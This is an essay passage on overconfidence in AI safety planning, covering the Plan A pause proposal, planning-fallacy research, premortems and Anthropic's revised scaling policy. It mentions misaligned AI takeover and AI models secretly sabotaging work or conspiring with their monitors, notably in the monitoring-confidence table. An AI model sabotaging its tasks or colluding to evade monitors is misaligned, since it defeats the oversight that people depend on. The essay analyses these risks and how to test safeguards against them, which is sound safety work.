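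The case for this depends heavily on an outcome forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the plan's authors, gives a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if companies race, and a 72% chance under Plan A, though he isn't confident in the exact figures. This would reduce the risk from 75% to 28%, removing about 63% of it. Suppose that a ten-year delay costs 10, on a scale where takeover costs 100. The plan is then worth its cost if the risk without it is above

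10 / 63 ≈ 16%.

Lifland's 75% is far above that. Someone who puts the risk at 10% is hardly complacent, but they should reject the plan if they accept all the other numbers.

Plan A also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will advance. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but says that anyone who disagrees should oppose the plan, since it demands large sacrifices to slow down something that would be slow anyway. If superintelligence comes sooner than the plan assumes, the 2029 deal may come too late. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo in July, give his median date for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, so by his own forecast there is about an even chance that the dangerous period will have started before the deal. He now favours regulating American companies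 first, for instance by limiting the share of computing power they can use for research, and inviting China to match the rules afterwards.

The plan also needs a forecast about politics, and its authors don't expect the plan to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give it a 3–15% chance, and that in their own analysis they estimate about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and estimate about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Friedman's main objection is that China would want access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Häggström's warning about self-fulfilling pessimism applies here, but it doesn't answer this objection,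 because the two governments could trust each other to keep a deal and still disagree about who gains from it.

A long delay is also dangerous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. The nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. One side might also hide a small share of its chips, perhaps 1.5%, and use them to build a dangerous AI in secret, which the group behind the plan estimates would take more than a decade. Over time, better chips and methods would greatly reduce the equipment needed to train such an AI. And the longer the world waits for AI's help, the longer it faces the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without it.

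Parts of Plan A make sense even to people who reject the whole. Inspectors would need devices that can show what a data centre is computing without revealing its secrets. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get these ready, while Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, some of the core work hasn't started or is behind schedule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware but would need major investment before they could verify others. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

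Friedman doesn't believe in the grand bargain but still calls research on verification a sensible investment. These views are consistent under the threshold rule. Suppose that having verification devices ready would raise the chance of a deal only from 5% to 6%. They would still be worth building if a deal were worth more than 100 times their cost.

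## Testing whether confidence in success is founded

How much to prepare depends on how well the preparations will work. The safety measure in the earlier example was worth its cost at any risk above 6.7%, assuming that it removed 30% of the harm. If the planners were too hopeful and the measure removes only 5%, the risk has to be above 40% to justify the cost. Planners usually make such estimates themselves, and they can believe in a plan without any evidence that it will work.

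### When a plan needs an assumption to be true

*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Arnold, 2024) describes a small exercise in which this happened. Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, had three junior AI alignment researchers play the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, one at a time. Players normally solve a level by trying moves and seeing what happens. Arnold instead asked each researcher to write a complete plan before making a move, guess how any unfamiliar part of the level worked, and give each step a probability.

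All three researchers decided that their level was practically impossible unless some assumption was true. They wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, but they gave it about a 70% chance, tried a plan that relied on it and failed. Each did this three times with a different assumption, and all nine plans failed. One researcher did lower his estimate to 60% after a failure.

If 70% had been right every time and the attempts had been independent, the chance of nine failures would have been

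0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002,

or about 1 in 50,000. Attempts by the same person on the same level aren't independent, but even if each researcher's three attempts count as one, the chance is only 2.7%.

The reasoning behind the 70% wasn't entirely foolish. Every level in the game has a solution, so if a player has ruled out everything else, the remaining idea must be right. But the researchers hadn't ruled out the solutions they hadn't thought of. Suppose a player at first gives their own idea a 10% chance of working and gives a 20% chance to some other solution that they have overlooked. Learning that exactly one of the two works raises the player's own idea to

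0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) ≈ 33%,

which is still far below 70%. In alignment research even this increase would be unjustified, because nobody has guaranteed that the problem has a solution.

The exercise was tiny and had no control group, and Arnold doesn't know whether the three had ever practised calibration. Puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive, but they are easier than research in other ways, because the player knows a solution exists and learns immediately whether a plan worked. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One person solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low probability. A third gave about 50% to each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were. The exercise is good evidence that intelligent people can make this error, but it doesn't show how often alignment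 researchers make it in their work.

Arnold found that a feeling of progress can also create false confidence. He tried several approaches to a physics problem, looked for things he had missed and made estimates. All of this felt productive, but he got the wrong answer. He thinks alignment researchers should worry about this, because getting results with today's models is not direct evidence that the same work will help with superintelligence.

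### Correcting a plan by the record of similar projects

The best-known evidence on overconfident plans concerns deadlines. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took more than 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half by their worst-case date.

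These students had years of experience with deadlines. In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that people making such predictions think mainly about how the present task will go and little about how earlier ones went. Recalling past assignments made little difference by itself. Predictions became accurate on average only when students had to describe how the new assignment might go if it followed the pattern of the old ones. People who predicted when someone else would finish tended to guess too late, so asking an outsider can replace an optimistic bias with a pessimistic one.

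Planners of a large project can use other people's experience. In a 2002 study, the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought honest forecasters would have learned from such consistent errors, so they mostly blamed promoters who deliberately gave low figures to get projects approved. Better forecasting methods won't correct deliberate underestimates unless someone other than the promoter applies them.

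Flyvbjerg's remedy is to raise the new estimate by the base rate of overruns in similar finished projects. A 2004 report for the UK Department for Transport concluded that a rail project should add 40% to its budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. Edinburgh's tram line was an early test. Its planners expected it to cost £320 million, and his method gave an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million. The final bill was £776 million for a shorter line than planned, so the correction was in the right direction but far too small.

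The UK Treasury also tells government departments to adjust their estimates for optimism. Departments start by adding up to 24% to the estimated cost of a standard building and up to 200% to that of new equipment or software. They may use a smaller figure only once they have evidence that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns.

The same guidance increases estimates of the time needed for equipment and software by up to 54%. Suppose an AI company expects to build safeguards in a year, but allows 18.5 months because of this record. If the danger begins at 80-hour tasks and the time horizon doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, the company has to start when the time horizon is about three hours instead of ten.

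Nobody has a record of past attempts to align a superintelligence. But an alignment plan also includes ordinary tasks, such as hiring specialists, securing computers and testing software, and planners can check how long these took before. If even these tasks usually run late, planners have reason to doubt the schedule for the rest of the plan.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A record of past projects shows how often similar plans fail, but not how this one might. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem" for that purpose, which he described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007:

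1. The leader explains the plan to the team.
2. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has been carried out and has failed completely.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason for the failure they can think of.
4. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete.
5. The planners look for ways to prevent the most serious problems.

Having people write separately stops them from repeating the first worry they hear. Starting from the assumption that the plan has failed also lets junior staff criticise it without seeming disloyal.

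A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington supports telling a team that the plan "has failed" instead of asking what might go wrong. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, when the outcome was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. Klein cites the experiment and writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. That overstates the findings, because the experiment measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether the reasons were right.

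In 2010 Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem on students evaluating a plan for a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. That helps if they were too confident to begin with, but it doesn't show that their new level of confidence was right.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies much the same idea to AI as a whole. He assumes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have caused it. His answers include terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, AI systems taking control, a few people using AI to seize power, and authoritarian countries overtaking democracies.

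But he thinks the most likely cause is a "hot mess" with no single culprit. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models, leaving the best AI available only to the companies that build it and to the military. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

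This exercise shows that precautions against different dangers conflict, which a separate list for each danger could miss. For example, restricting access to powerful AI makes it harder for terrorists to use but also concentrates power. Barak therefore looks for measures that help in most of the scenarios, such as better alignment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and giving courts, legislators and journalists access to strong AI so that they can oversee those in power.

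Barak still calls himself an optimist and expects things to go well, so imagining failure doesn't require expecting it. His essay lacks some advantages of Klein's method, though, because he wrote the list alone and imagined the failure of the world's response to AI, which nobody planned as a whole. A colleague who wanted a long pause would probably have thought of different failures.

### Questions to ask about a confident plan

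Barak's confidence depends on his openly stated assumption that today's models make mistakes related to the task they have been given, but don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. If so, one AI can monitor another without the two conspiring. He accepts that this might change as models improve, and wants developers to look for signs of that change throughout training. He notes that some people think models may already be conspiring too skilfully for anyone to notice. A test that found no sign of conspiracy would not reassure someone who believed that.

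Suppose an AI company is 90% confident that its monitoring will catch any model that tries to sabotage its work. The table gives five questions to ask the company, with invented answers.

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true, and how likely is it? | "Our monitoring has to work" | "The monitor must not conspire with the model (85%), and must understand what it is doing (70%)" |
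| What result would lower your confidence? | "A serious incident" | "Missing more than 5% of planted sabotage attempts" |
| Have you run that test? | "Customers are happy with the model" | "Outsiders planted 200 attempts, and we caught 194" |
| What will you do if the plan fails? | "Respond appropriately" | "Go back to the previous model within a day" |
| Who can stop the work? | "The head of the product team" | "A safety officer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch" |

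Even the better answers may not support the company's 90% confidence. If the monitoring needs both assumptions to hold, and 70% is the chance of the second given the first, the chance that both hold is about 60%, so the company has to explain why its confidence is higher. The successful test may justify the higher figure, but only if the monitor would probably have failed it had the assumptions been false. If the planted attempts were much cruder than anything a capable model would try, catching 194 of them is weak evidence that the monitor would catch real ones.

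### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is a useful case because the company made a public commitment, tried to keep it for more than two years and then explained why it had changed its mind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to strengthening safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pausing training or delaying release if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't.

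That commitment had never been absolute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. But many people thought the commitment was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him it was binding more than a dozen times.

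Anthropic (2026) reports which of its hopes for the policy came true. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. It had also hoped that measured abilities would show clearly when a model became dangerous, and that governments would then require safeguards across the industry. Neither happened to the extent it expected. The report is unusually candid, but Anthropic doesn't say how likely it had thought each hope was to come true. A reader in 2023 couldn't have known how much the promise depended on these hopes.

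Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rests on a different assumption, that if the company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. That is plausible, but the company gives no probability for it either. A pause by a leading company might instead frighten governments into acting. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, considers this possibility in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but thinks that without clear evidence of danger most people would see a pause as crying wolf.

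Anthropic specified results that should lower its confidence and ran the tests, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk of them helping someone make weapons was low. But passing these tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

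Another threshold in the policy is AI that doubles the overall rate of AI progress compared with 2018–2024. METR's November report on Anthropic doesn't settle whether AI has crossed it, because METR used a different baseline and researchers disagree about how much AI contributes. So although the threshold sounds precise, Anthropic could cross it without anyone being sure.

The old commitment also gave Anthropic a reason to misread its own tests. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not crossed the most dangerous thresholds, because crossing them would have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. This pressure is one of the best arguments for the change, since people judge risks more honestly when an alarming answer doesn't threaten their company. But if no result has serious consequences, the test does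 little to protect anyone.

The new policy contains a weaker plan for failure. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risks are under control. It also promises to delay if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. The company could then continue development, but it would have to publish its reasoning and explain what it had done to encourage regulation.

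The power to stop the work lies mainly inside Anthropic. Under the February policy, the chief executive and a safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. In April, the company let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports that in September it granted outside evaluators permanent access. Outsiders with good access can discover that a plan is failing and may be able to warn the public, but access does not give them the power to stop it.

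Critics disagree about what Anthropic did wrong. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He replied that they had been clear, and that this was different from saying they would never change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is glad that Anthropic admitted the change before it had to choose between a pause and a broken promise. But he thinks the company benefited from people's belief in the commitment, and that outsiders can now only decide whether to trust its leaders.

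Williams and Freund were also worried at first but became more positive. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and now reports regularly on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund argue that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They also suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises about things within its control, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. This partly addresses Karnofsky's worry that commitments made in ignorance can force a company to do the wrong thing, because a company can commit to how it will make a decision without fixing the outcome in advance.

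Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a serious cost to itself. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a binding commitment. The pause is too recent to show how long it will last or what it will cost. Pausing releases also doesn't mean pausing development, and a lasting pause in releases would create one of the conditions in Barak's scenario, in which only the companies themselves can use the best AI.

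A promise to stop is also hard to rely on when nobody knows what would trigger it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That sentence doesn't specify what result would change the company's position. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small. The belief may be correct, but a company whose strategy depends on it should be able to describe the evidence that would count against it.

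### Whether effort requires optimism

In *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, von Wendt (2023) defines optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than they deserve. Publishers rejected his first three novels before his fourth became a bestseller, and he thinks that without optimism he would have stopped writing. He estimates that about 80% of his working time has gone into failures.

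But writing another novel took little except his spare time, and he never took on large debts for the companies he founded. Von Wendt concludes that optimism is useful when failure does little harm and success is valuable. He would encourage optimism in a researcher trying an unlikely approach to alignment, but not in a company deciding whether to build superintelligence. As titotal pointed out in reply, his definition of optimism doesn't fit everyone who uses the word. Some people who call themselves AI optimists simply think the evidence supports their view, and the way to answer them is to discuss that evidence.

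Buehler, Griffin and Johanna Peetz later tested whether hopeful predictions make people finish sooner. They nudged people to predict earlier or later finishing times and found that earlier predictions sped up tasks people could complete in one sitting. On longer projects with several stages, people who predicted earlier finishing times started sooner but didn't finish sooner. Aligning advanced AI is much more like the longer projects.

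Some people work better when they expect to do badly. In 1986 the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied "defensive pessimists". These people have usually done well in the past, but before a test they set low expectations and think through everything that could go wrong. In the study, they performed as well as optimists. When the experimenters told some of them that they would probably do well, those people did worse, apparently because reassurance disrupted how they prepared.

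The participants were students doing short tasks, so the results are weak evidence about how to run a research laboratory. Defensive pessimists are also biased, since they predict worse results than their records justify. The useful part may be the preparation, which a person can do without believing that failure is likely. Norem and Cantor's results do show that high expectations aren't necessary for good work, and that cheering everyone up may harm some people.

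Testing whether confidence is founded is harder when success depends on other people's expectations, as in Häggström's warning about self-fulfilling pessimism. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for a company, on an invented scale.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

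Both companies would most like to hold back together. Let p be the chance, in one company's view, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice if

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p),

which means any p above two-thirds. If both put the chance at 60%, both will race, and each will think that its doubts were justified. If both put it at 80%, both will hold back, and their trust will look equally justified. The same two companies can therefore make either forecast come true.

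Karnofsky thinks the real situation is different, because some companies just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, racing while the other company holds back would then be worth 12 to them instead of 8. Such a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so more trust wouldn't help. Pessimism about cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling if the payoff is 8 but correct if it is 12. To tell which case applies, a forecaster needs to find out what each company would gain by racing alone.

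Even where trust matters, nobody has to exaggerate the chance of cooperation to make it possible. A company can be firm about what it will do and still be honest about what it expects to happen. For example, it could promise to hold back if it can verify that its rival is doing the same, and otherwise to race. In the original table, this is better than always racing if there is any chance that the rival will hold back, because the company no longer risks holding back alone. A company that thinks cooperation has only a 20% chance can sincerely make that promise.

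Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is partly an offer of this kind. But the promise applies only if there is strong evidence that every leading competitor is careful, so one reckless leading competitor would release Anthropic from it.
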